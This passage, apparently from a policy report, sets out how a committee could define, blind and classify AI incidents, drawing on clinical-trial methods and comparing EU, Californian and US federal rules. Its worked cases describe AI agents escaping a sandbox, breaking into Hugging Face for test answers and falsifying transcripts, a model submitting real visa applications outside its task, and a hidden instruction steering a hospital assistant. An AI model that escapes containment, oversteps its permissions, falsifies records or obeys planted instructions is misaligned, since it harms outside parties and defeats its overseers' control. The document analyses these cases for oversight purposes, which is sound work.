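| Members | Qualifications and conflicts of interest | Financial and professional ties to AI developers |
| Decisions | Number of reviewers, and how they settle disagreements | Whether a language model may take part |
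| Quality checks | How many decided cases a second group re-reads | The same |
| Changes | Who may amend the charter | What happens to incidents already decided |

Trials fix these rules in advance because people who already know the cases can see whom each wording would favour. Suppose a regulator is deciding how many people a data leak must affect to count as serious, and a company has just exposed the records of 900 users. The company will argue for a threshold of 1,000 and its critics for 500. Either number might be reasonable, but choosing one now also decides that company's case. Minor rules can matter just as much, as RECORD's rule on deaths from unknown causes did.

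Definitions of AI incidents will probably go out of date faster than definitions of a heart attack. Arnold and Llerena expect reporting rules to change as governments learn which capabilities and uses matter most, and note that some events may become less important to report once people understand them. A charter therefore needs an amendment procedure. The organisers could date each version, apply it only to later referrals, and have the committee reassess a sample of older incidents under the new wording. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a recorded rise in serious incidents was real or caused by the amendment.

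### One trial, two definitions of a heart attack

A clear definition can be disputed even if it is fixed in advance and applied consistently. The EXCEL trial compared two treatments for a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart muscle. It randomly assigned 1,905 patients to bypass surgery or to stents, small mesh tubes that hold the artery open. The main outcome combined death, stroke and heart attack. After five years, 22.0% of the stent patients and 19.2% of the bypass patients had had at least one of these, a difference that could have been due to chance.

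Stenting and surgery both injure some heart muscle and raise enzyme levels, so the trial needed a rule for when this injury counted as a heart attack. Its protocol used the same threshold after either procedure: an enzyme level more than ten times the normal limit, or more than five times with other evidence, such as a change in the ECG. The Third Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, a standard the main cardiology societies had agreed on, always requires other evidence and sets a higher enzyme threshold after surgery than after stenting.

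In 2020 the trial's researchers, led by John Gregson and Gregg Stone, published the share of patients who had a heart attack caused by the procedure under each definition:

| Definition | Stents | Bypass surgery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trial protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Third universal definition | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Surgery looked worse under the first definition and better under the second. The gap between the treatments moved by about four percentage points, more than the 2.8-point difference in the trial's main result.

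The protocol's defenders could point out that the researchers had chosen the definition before they knew the results and had applied it to both treatments. Gregson, Stone and colleagues also found that heart attacks under the protocol's definition were associated with a higher risk of later cardiovascular death after either procedure. Under the universal definition, the association was clear only after surgery. Critics replied that surgeons handle the heart directly, so enzyme levels rise more after bypass surgery even when the patient has had no heart attack in the usual sense. They thought a definition that could be met by enzyme levels alone counted too many surgical patients as having had heart attacks. They also objected that the trial's main reports had left out the results under the universal definition.

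A more reliable committee could not have settled this argument, because its members might agree perfectly under either definition. AI incidents require a similar choice between definitions. A definition based on harm to people will tend to pick out companies whose products have many users, while one based on loss of control will tend to pick out laboratories that run many tests of autonomous agents. Publishing results under both would at least show when a comparison between companies depends on the definition used.

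### Thresholds in law and official guidance

Several definitions of a reportable AI incident already exist, and they differ more than the two definitions in EXCEL.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results (DLA Piper, 2025): death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Three of the four include the word "serious", so whether an incident qualifies often depends on how people interpret that word.

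The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to make the wording more precise, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the factors for judging harm to property include how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU directives on irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. A committee applying these factors would still have to decide how much damage is enough to meet the threshold.

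Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the Act to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice for these developers goes beyond the four results in the Act by setting a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches as well as serious harm, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. The Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding.

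California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. One covers death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Another covers death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth does not require harm, but it applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

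New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. Both take effect at the beginning of 2027, so neither applies to incidents in 2026.

US federal agencies took a different approach in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It uses the current administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for highly capable AI. Under the guidance, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its measures for human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

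"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a malicious email tricks an agent into leaking files, the leak is therefore not primarily a control incident, but it may be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information, so one event can be both.

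The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. It advises companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and lists severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and give the same event different scores.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each rulebook

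In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the solutions to the test.

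According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the agents took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI said it had not instructed or foreseen this, and that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

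California nevertheless decided that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. Nobody died or suffered an injury, so only the category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its requirements one by one:

| Requirement | Argument that the break-in met it | Argument that it did not |
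|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking on a set task, and OpenAI did not plan an attack on a real company | The agents were in a test of offensive hacking |
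| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage | Most improvements in capability have that effect, and this incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries |

An incident must meet all three requirements, so doubt about any of them lowers the chance that it qualifies. Someone who put the chances of meeting them at 70%, 80% and 30% would put the chance of meeting all three at only about 17%, if the judgments were independent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3). Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has increased until someone has investigated. A reporting duty that depends on those answers may therefore fail to produce the information needed to find them.

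OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Part of the dispute is whether the Act applied at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. For this reason, cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a European policy institute, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the news service MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and attacks real systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that their developers never release.

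The other part of the dispute is whether the break-in was serious enough. Fischer and Presta write that the definition arguably does not cover the break-in, since it led to none of the four results in the Act. They cite as support an article by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. A case file should therefore include the original legal analyses, because even a careful summary can misreport which side an author takes.

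OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not establish that the EU AI Act covered its incident, because a company may report an incident as a precaution. The AI Office's response does not establish this either. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic while questions remained about whether the Act covered their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

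The federal definition is easier to apply. Nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox or attack another company, and both actions broke limits that OpenAI had set. The break-in was therefore a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The classification is retrospective, since the agencies published their definition three months later.

| Rulebook | Was the break-in reportable or covered? | Main reason |
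|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Below the reporting threshold |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not, had they been in force | The same definition as California's |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Unreleased model, and no clear case of the listed harms |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if it extends to unreleased models | It includes cybersecurity breaches |
| UK and EU data protection law | Yes, if the agents breached the security of personal data | HSF Kramer finds that an attack needs no human attacker to be reportable |
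| US federal guidance | Yes, as a control incident, but reporting is voluntary | Significant actions that nobody had instructed |

### Separating facts from rules

Some of these disagreements are about facts. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found falsified transcripts, which strengthen the case that the agents used deceptive techniques, although those falsifications were small tests. A committee could weigh that evidence and revise its answer.

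Two adjudicators could agree on every action the agents took in the break-in and still disagree about whether it "materially increased" catastrophic risk, if they have different ideas of how much extra risk is material. More facts would do little to settle this. A charter can reduce this kind of disagreement by defining the phrase, as long as the legislature or regulator accepts the definition.

Even if adjudicators agreed on every fact and definition, some incidents would still be classified differently under different rulebooks. The same break-in can fall below California's threshold and above the federal one because California's law mostly requires physical or very large financial harm, while the federal definition requires only that an agent crossed a boundary. A committee cannot make the two classifications match, because each is correct under its own rules.

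These differences have a large effect on incident counts, and therefore on a reader's impression of 2026. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition in the state laws. Yet Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misaligned behaviour.

A committee could deal with this by recording its findings separately from the labels. It would first decide what the agents did, who had instructed them, which limits they broke and whom they harmed. Staff would then compare those findings with each rulebook. If a legal question remained open, the committee could give a conditional answer, such as "reportable under the EU code if the code covers unreleased models". The AI Office or a court would decide whether the condition held. If a legislature later changed a threshold,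 staff could relabel old incidents without asking adjudicators to reread every file.

### Turning a vague phrase into questions

The federal definition of a control incident depends on the phrase "significant uninstructed actions", but the agencies do not define "significant". The rule below illustrates one way to define it, but nobody has tested the rule.

1. Did the agent take the action?
2. Did it do so without direction from its operator or an attacker?
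3. Did the action cross a limit that the operator had set, either in its instructions or in the design of the system?
4. Did the action do at least one of the following?
   - Reach a person, account or system outside the operator's organisation that was not part of the task
   - Obtain passwords or permissions that the operator had not granted
   - Disable, evade or falsify monitoring
   - Destroy data that the operator could not restore within a day

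Instead of a plain "yes" or "no", adjudicators could choose from four answers:

| Answer | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Yes | A reliable record shows it directly |
| Probable | No single record shows it, but the evidence makes it more likely than not |
| Insufficient evidence | Key records are missing or conflict, and the rest of the evidence does not make it more likely than not |
| No | The file contains the records that would show it, and they do not |

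The definition of "no" is deliberately strict. An adjudicator who finds no sign of an action in incomplete logs has to answer "insufficient evidence".

Adjudicators rank answers from strongest to weakest as "yes", "probable", "insufficient evidence" and "no". For the fourth question, they use the strongest answer they give to any item on the list, because one item is enough. The weakest answer across the four questions then decides the label, because the incident has to meet all four conditions. An incident with three "yes" answers and one "probable" is a probable control incident. Any "no" rules the label out. If there is no "no" but at least one "insufficient evidence", the incident is undetermined.

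The table applies the rule to two real incidents and two invented ones. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the second real incident. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. In the first invented incident, a malicious email tricks an agent into sending out customer files. In the second, a company's only copy of a database disappears while an agent with permission to delete it is running, and the company has lost the agent's instructions and the log of its commands.

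| Question | Hugging Face | Visa forms | Malicious email | Lost database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent act? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probable |
| 2. Without direction? | Yes | Yes | No | Insufficient evidence |
| 3. Past a limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Insufficient evidence |
| 4. Any item on the list? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label | Control incident | Control incident | Not a control incident | Undetermined |

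If the company later found the instructions, and they showed that nobody had asked for the deletion and that the agent was supposed to leave the database alone, the answers to the second and third questions would become "yes". The label would then change to "probable control incident". It would be only "probable" because the log of commands would still be missing.

The rule classifies the visa forms episode as a control incident because the model reached an outside system that was not part of its task. This is a judgment, and some people would call the episode trivial because the State Department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anyone who disagrees with the rule can propose amending that item, for example to require some effect on the outside system. The agencies would then decide the question, instead of each adjudicator deciding it privately.

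Splitting a phrase into questions can improve agreement if the separate questions are much easier than the original one, but each added question is another chance for error. An adjudicator who answers each of four questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Splitting also shows organisers where adjudicators disagree. If they agree on everything except whether an operator had set a limit, the charter needs clearer wording on limits.

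Near misses need a further question, because adjudicators may imagine very different chains of events when judging what was "reasonably foreseeable". The charter could ask whether the answers would have met the rule if the safeguard that stopped the agent had failed and everything else had stayed the same. An agent that tried a stolen password and was stopped by one working safeguard would count as a near miss, but an agent that would have needed three separate failures to get out would not.

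The body that sets a legal duty also has to decide whether "probable" is enough to trigger it. According to Taylor Wessing, under the EU's draft guidance for high-risk systems, the duty to report begins when a company establishes that its system caused a potentially serious incident, or sees a reasonable likelihood that it did.

### What errors at a threshold cost

Suppose a committee classifies 1,000 incidents, of which 50 are truly serious. It recognises 80% of the serious ones (its sensitivity) and clears 96% of the others (its specificity).

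| | Truly serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Committee labels it serious | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Committee labels it not serious | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The committee classifies 952 of the 1,000 incidents correctly, but 38 of the 78 it flags as serious, almost half, are false alarms. There are so many because the 4% error rate applies to the 950 incidents that are not serious. A company whose incident was flagged could fairly complain if a regulator fined it on that label alone.

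Organisers can reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter, but the committee will then miss more serious incidents. The next table compares this committee with a stricter and a more lenient version, using invented but plausible error rates. The last three columns give the total cost of the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed serious incident as 1, 10 or 20:

total cost = false alarms + (cost of one miss × number of misses)

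| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | As 10 | As 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 60% | 98% | 19 | 20 | 39 | 219 | 419 |
| Middle | 80% | 96% | 38 | 10 | 48 | 138 | 238 |
| Lenient | 94% | 88% | 114 | 3 | 117 | 144 | 174 |

Each version results in the least harm under one of the three assumptions, so no threshold is best for every purpose. If the label only requires a company to send a short notice, a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed incident, and the lenient version makes sense. If the label leads to a fine or a public finding of fault, a false alarm can be as harmful as a missed incident, which favours the strict version.

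The same reasoning gives a rule for single incidents. If a miss is w times as costly as a false alarm, labelling an incident serious has the lower expected cost when:

probability that it is serious > 1 / (1 + w)

If a miss is ten times as bad as wrongly applying the label, the label is worth applying above a probability of about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%. A regulator could therefore require a notice for incidents in the "probable" and "insufficient evidence" groups but reserve penalties for those where every answer is "yes". Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar division, with light reporting duties for a wide range of incidents and more demanding disclosures for a narrower one.

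A committee with a specificity of 96% would wrongly rate 1,200 of 30,000 minor incidents as serious, which may be more than its staff could recheck. Many of these would probably be incidents just below the threshold, where adjudicators find it hardest to agree. A quick first check could clear the obviously minor incidents and leave the committee more time for the borderline ones, but any serious incident it wrongly cleared would never reach an adjudicator.

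## Blinding the adjudicators

Adjudicators have the most freedom in borderline cases, where knowing which company built the system could influence the decision. Blinding keeps such information from them. Clinical trials have used it for decades, but there is conflicting evidence on how much it changes their results.

### Judging the same patients twice

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) uses the usable results from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which two assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome but only one knew which treatment each patient had received. Most outcomes called for judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

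The team compared the two sets of judgments as the Cochrane review did, so a ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better. The ratio averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that average, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 under blinded assessment would have an odds ratio of about 0.51 under unblinded assessment.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors did, by 18% in the control groups and 35% in the groups receiving the new treatment. Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and relabelling a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias in favour of the new treatment.

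A committee could get nearly all its labels right and still favour one developer. Suppose it reviews 100 incidents from each of two developers, and 20 of each developer's incidents are serious. If its only mistakes are labelling four of one developer's serious incidents as minor, 98% of its labels are right, but that developer appears to have a fifth fewer serious incidents than the other.

The same team found similar effects with other kinds of outcome. In 16 trials that used rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68%, with a confidence interval of 14% to 230% (*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, 2013). *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) reports a 27% exaggeration in seven trials that measured the time until an event. The bias seemed to run the other way in four unusual trials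 of an eye infection, which compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug. Unblinded assessors in those trials tended to favour the older, intravenous route. The direction of bias probably depends on what assessors expect, so adjudicators might be lenient towards an AI company they admire and harsh towards one they distrust.

### Comparing different trials

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect on average. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared trials with and without blinding from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio across 397 trials was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18).

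The two designs can give different answers because MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may differ in more than blinding. For example, trials run in ordinary clinics may be less likely to use blinding, and their patients may also benefit less from the treatment. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.80 in the blinded trials and 0.89 in the unblinded ones, and unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by lowering the odds ratio 10%. The unblinded trials will then report about 0.80 (0.89 × 0.90), the same as the blinded trials, and the comparison will show no bias. When two assessors judge the same patients, differences between trials cannot hide the bias.

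But trials that use both kinds of assessor are rare and may not be typical. Of the 21 in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and half had 172 patients or fewer. The two assessors could also differ in ways other than blinding, for instance when one examined a wound and the other saw a photograph. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded adjudication committees, partly because these often know the first assessor's verdict, so their figures do not contradict the Cochrane review's average of 1.00 for hospitals and committees.

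Study design does not explain all of the conflict. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 studies that compared different trials and still found that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits, with a ratio of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). But the ratio was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) in the only study that adjusted for other differences between trials. For drug side effects, which resemble AI incidents more than treatment benefits do, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07).

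Cancer trials provide a further test because hospital doctors often know the treatment, while central reviewers judge the same patients from their scans. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. Hospital doctors slightly exaggerated the benefit for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies (ratio 0.95, 0.91 to 0.98, in 92 trial reports), but not for the share of patients whose tumours shrank (1.00, 0.91 to 1.09, in 74 reports).

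The effect is probably small partly because both groups measured tumours against published criteria. But Funada and colleagues could confirm blinding of the central reviewers in only 63% of the reports. They also found that many trials had used both kinds of assessor but published results from only one. If trials tended to leave out embarrassing differences between the two, the true bias would be larger.

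The evidence fits the idea that blinding matters most when assessors rely on impressions and least when they apply fixed criteria, although neither Hróbjartsson's team nor MetaBLIND found a clear link with how subjective the outcome was. A precise charter may therefore provide some of the same protection against bias as blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that no analysis can reliably remove the bias afterwards. For AI incidents, this supports hiding information that adjudicators can easily do without, but not evidence they need.

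### What there is to hide in an AI incident

An AI incident has no treatment group to conceal, but other information could sway adjudicators.

| Information | Bias it could cause | What adjudicators lose without it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Leniency or harshness towards a company | Past incidents and the model's abilities | State the relevant facts without the names |
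| Reporter | Trusting an official more than a user | How the reporter knows what happened | Give the reporter's role and any conflict of interest |
| Developer's classification | Staying close to the developer's label | The technical reasoning behind it | Include the evidence but hold back the label |
| Press coverage | Accepting a story's account of who was to blame | Statements from witnesses | Extract the statements and leave out the article |
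| Other adjudicators' votes | Following the first or most senior voter | Very little on a first reading | Reveal them after everyone has voted |
| Outcome | Judging the same conduct more harshly if harm followed | The basis for judging severity | Reveal it after the judgment on conduct |

The evidence for most of these biases comes from other fields. In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin randomly assigned reviewers at a computer science conference to see or not see each paper's author names. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend a paper from a top company. There is less direct evidence that knowing who reported an incident would have a similar effect. Hiding the reporter's role could also do harm, because a user who watched an event knows more than someone who read about it.

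A developer's label may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set the sentence a prosecutor demanded. Those who rolled a high number gave average sentences of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low number. A developer's label is better informed than a dice roll, so it could be even harder to ignore.

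A developer's own assessment of an incident may change, as it did when Anthropic reassessed its cybersecurity incidents and found alignment problems, including "recklessness". Adjudicators who read the case in July would have been anchored to a different assessment from those who read it later.

Press reports can frame the same event differently. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents were "acting on their own", wording that suggests a loss of control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes applications that "tests recorded", which suggests a problem with testing.

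Experts are also vulnerable to this kind of context. *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint examiners. Each examiner saw a pair of prints that they had judged a match years earlier, but was told that the prints came from a notorious false match. Only one still called the pair a match. Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are, but the study does show that a story about a case can change an expert's reading of the same evidence.

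Other people's votes can have a similar effect. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They followed the actors about a third of the time, although people working alone almost never made the mistake. Few judgments about AI incidents are as clear as the length of a line, so adjudicators may have more reason to defer to one another.

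### Outcome and hindsight bias

The strongest evidence for blinding concerns the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

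Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found it even in people who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who had been told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Telling adjudicators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

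Both biases matter for AI incidents because many disputes are about conduct. If an agent deletes a folder it had no permission to touch, it has crossed the same limit whether or not the company has a backup. Hindsight bias would particularly affect judgments of whether a harm was "reasonably foreseeable", the phrase US federal guidance uses to define a control near-miss.

### Judging conduct before outcome

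Adjudicators eventually need to know the outcome, because they cannot judge severity without it. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a method forensic scientists have for similar situations, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later revise that record within limits, but has to document the change. This makes the examiner less likely to find features in a smudged print just because the suspect's print has them.

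A committee on AI incidents could use the same order:

1. Each adjudicator reads the instructions, permissions and actions, and answers the questions about conduct.
2. Staff lock the answers, with the reasons and the time.
3. Staff reveal the effects on people, property and other systems, and the adjudicator judges severity.
4. Staff reveal the developer's classification, and the adjudicator says whether it points to any evidence the file left out.

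An adjudicator who wants to change an earlier answer would have to identify the new fact that justifies the change. Learning that an agent's message reached 400 customers might reveal that the agent had access to a mailing list, which is relevant to conduct, but a customer's financial loss would not justify a change. The committee should keep both versions of each answer, because the changes show whether outcomes sway its members. If adjudicators revise 2 of 50 conduct judgments after learning that nobody was harmed, but make 12 of 50 harsher after learning that somebody was, the outcome is probably influencing them.

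Some charter questions mix conduct with outcome and need to be split. Under the illustrative rule for control incidents, for example, adjudicators decide whether an agent destroyed data that the operator could not restore within a day. Whether the agent deleted the data belongs in the first stage, and whether the operator could restore it in time belongs in the third.

Adjudicators may also guess that something bad happened just because the case reached them. Mixing in harmless incidents, such as those from a random sample of undisputed cases, would make that guess less reliable. Staging takes longer, so a committee might reserve it for cases where the conduct is disputed.

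### Redacting the visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications during a test, an example of how much a case file can conceal. EconoTimes reports that the model submitted one in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas. Hoefer adds that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

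| Detail | How it identifies the developer | Replacement in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic" and "Claude", including in logs | Directly | "The developer" and "the model" |
| October 2026 disclosure | A search for the date finds it | Leave out |
| State Department website | News reports named it | "A government agency's public website" |
| Visa applications | They appeared in headlines | "A government form" |
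| 20 applications, in May and August | The number and dates are distinctive | "Once, then between 10 and 30 times about three months later" |
| Homicide tip in Philadelphia | It came from the same disclosure | Leave out and treat as a separate incident |
| Developer's report to the government | News reports mentioned it | Hold back until after the severity judgment |
| Practice form that failed to load | Readers of the news may remember it | Keep, because it explains the conduct |

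The summary that adjudicators read first could then be:

> A developer asked an AI model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy did not load. The model found the real form on a government agency's public website and submitted an incomplete version. It did this once, then 10 to 30 times about three months later.

This version still contains enough to classify the episode as a control incident under the illustrative rule. For the severity judgment, staff would reveal that the forms were 20 visa applications, that the State Department had processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised. The type of form matters at this stage because a false visa application could have more serious consequences than a false library card application.

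Many adjudicators would still recognize the incident after redaction. A model that turns to a real government website when a practice form fails is memorable, and removing that detail would remove the conduct they have to judge. Hróbjartsson's team had a similar problem in medicine and had to exclude trials in which X-rays showed ceramic material, because it revealed the patient's treatment to supposedly blinded assessors. In AI logs, tool names or a model's writing style could have the same effect.

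The people who prepare the file can also introduce bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a blinded committee that relies on a summary by a researcher who knows which treatment the patient received. The researcher may overstate or understate parts of the event without the committee knowing. For AI incidents, one staff member could replace the identifying details, and another who does not know which developer is involved could write the summary from the redacted records.

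### Testing whether blinding held

Trials often report that assessors were blinded without explaining how. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five did not say how they had maintained it. A committee can check whether blinding worked by asking adjudicators after the first stage to name the developer, guessing if unsure, and to say which detail led them to that answer.

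The share of correct guesses is misleading by itself, because some developers appear more often than others. Suppose half the files come from developer A, 30% from B and 20% from C. Adjudicators guess A for 60% of files, B for 30% and C for 10%. They would be right by chance 41% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). The formula for kappa then shows how much they really knew:

| Correct guesses | Calculation | Kappa | Interpretation |
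|---:|---|---:|---|
| 45% | (0.45 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) | 0.07 | Blinding mostly held |
| 70% | (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) | 0.49 | Blinding often failed |

A low kappa is good here, unlike with agreement about labels. Staff should ask for the guess before revealing the outcome. In drug trials, assessors may guess the treatment correctly because a patient has obviously improved, not because anyone revealed it. This ambiguity is one reason CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials, dropped its request in 2010 that researchers report whether blinding had succeeded.

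A correct guess also does not prove bias. Adjudicators who recognise a company may still judge it fairly, and those who recognise an incident may rate it as more severe because the most serious incidents become famous. The committee can account for this by comparing ratings of the same incident from adjudicators who recognised it and those who did not. But people who follow AI news closely may differ in other ways too, so a convincing test would have to assign blinding at random.

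### Incidents that everyone recognises

Redaction cannot reliably disguise the Hugging Face break-in from an AI security expert. Removing the number of agents, the target and how the agents escaped would leave too little to judge, and the expert might still recognise the case. Adjudicators in such cases should receive the full evidence on conduct, and the committee should mark the published label as unblinded.

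Some blinding is still possible. Adjudicators can vote without seeing one another's answers, and staff can withhold the developer's classification from anyone who has not already read it. The committee can also give one narrow question to someone who does not know the case. For example, an engineer could judge only whether an agent went beyond the permitted systems, using the agent's instructions and a list of its network connections, with the names replaced and no mention that the incident had made headlines.

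Early referral can also help, because committee members who receive a case before it becomes public can record their views on conduct before they read anyone else's. If the story is already public, the committee could look for adjudicators who have not followed it, such as aviation accident investigators. They would have fewer prior opinions but would also know less about AI, so they would need a technical adviser to explain the logs without giving a view on the label.

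## Choosing adjudicators and combining their judgments

Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden instruction, and a hospital's AI assistant follows it and moves a patient down the waiting list. The patient gets worse. A security engineer can judge whether someone attacked the system, a machine learning engineer can explain why the assistant followed the instruction, and a doctor can say whether the delay did harm. A lawyer can then say whether that harm meets a legal definition. Few people could answer all four questions well, so a committee on AI incidents needs members from several fields and a rule for combining their answers.

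### Who should answer which question

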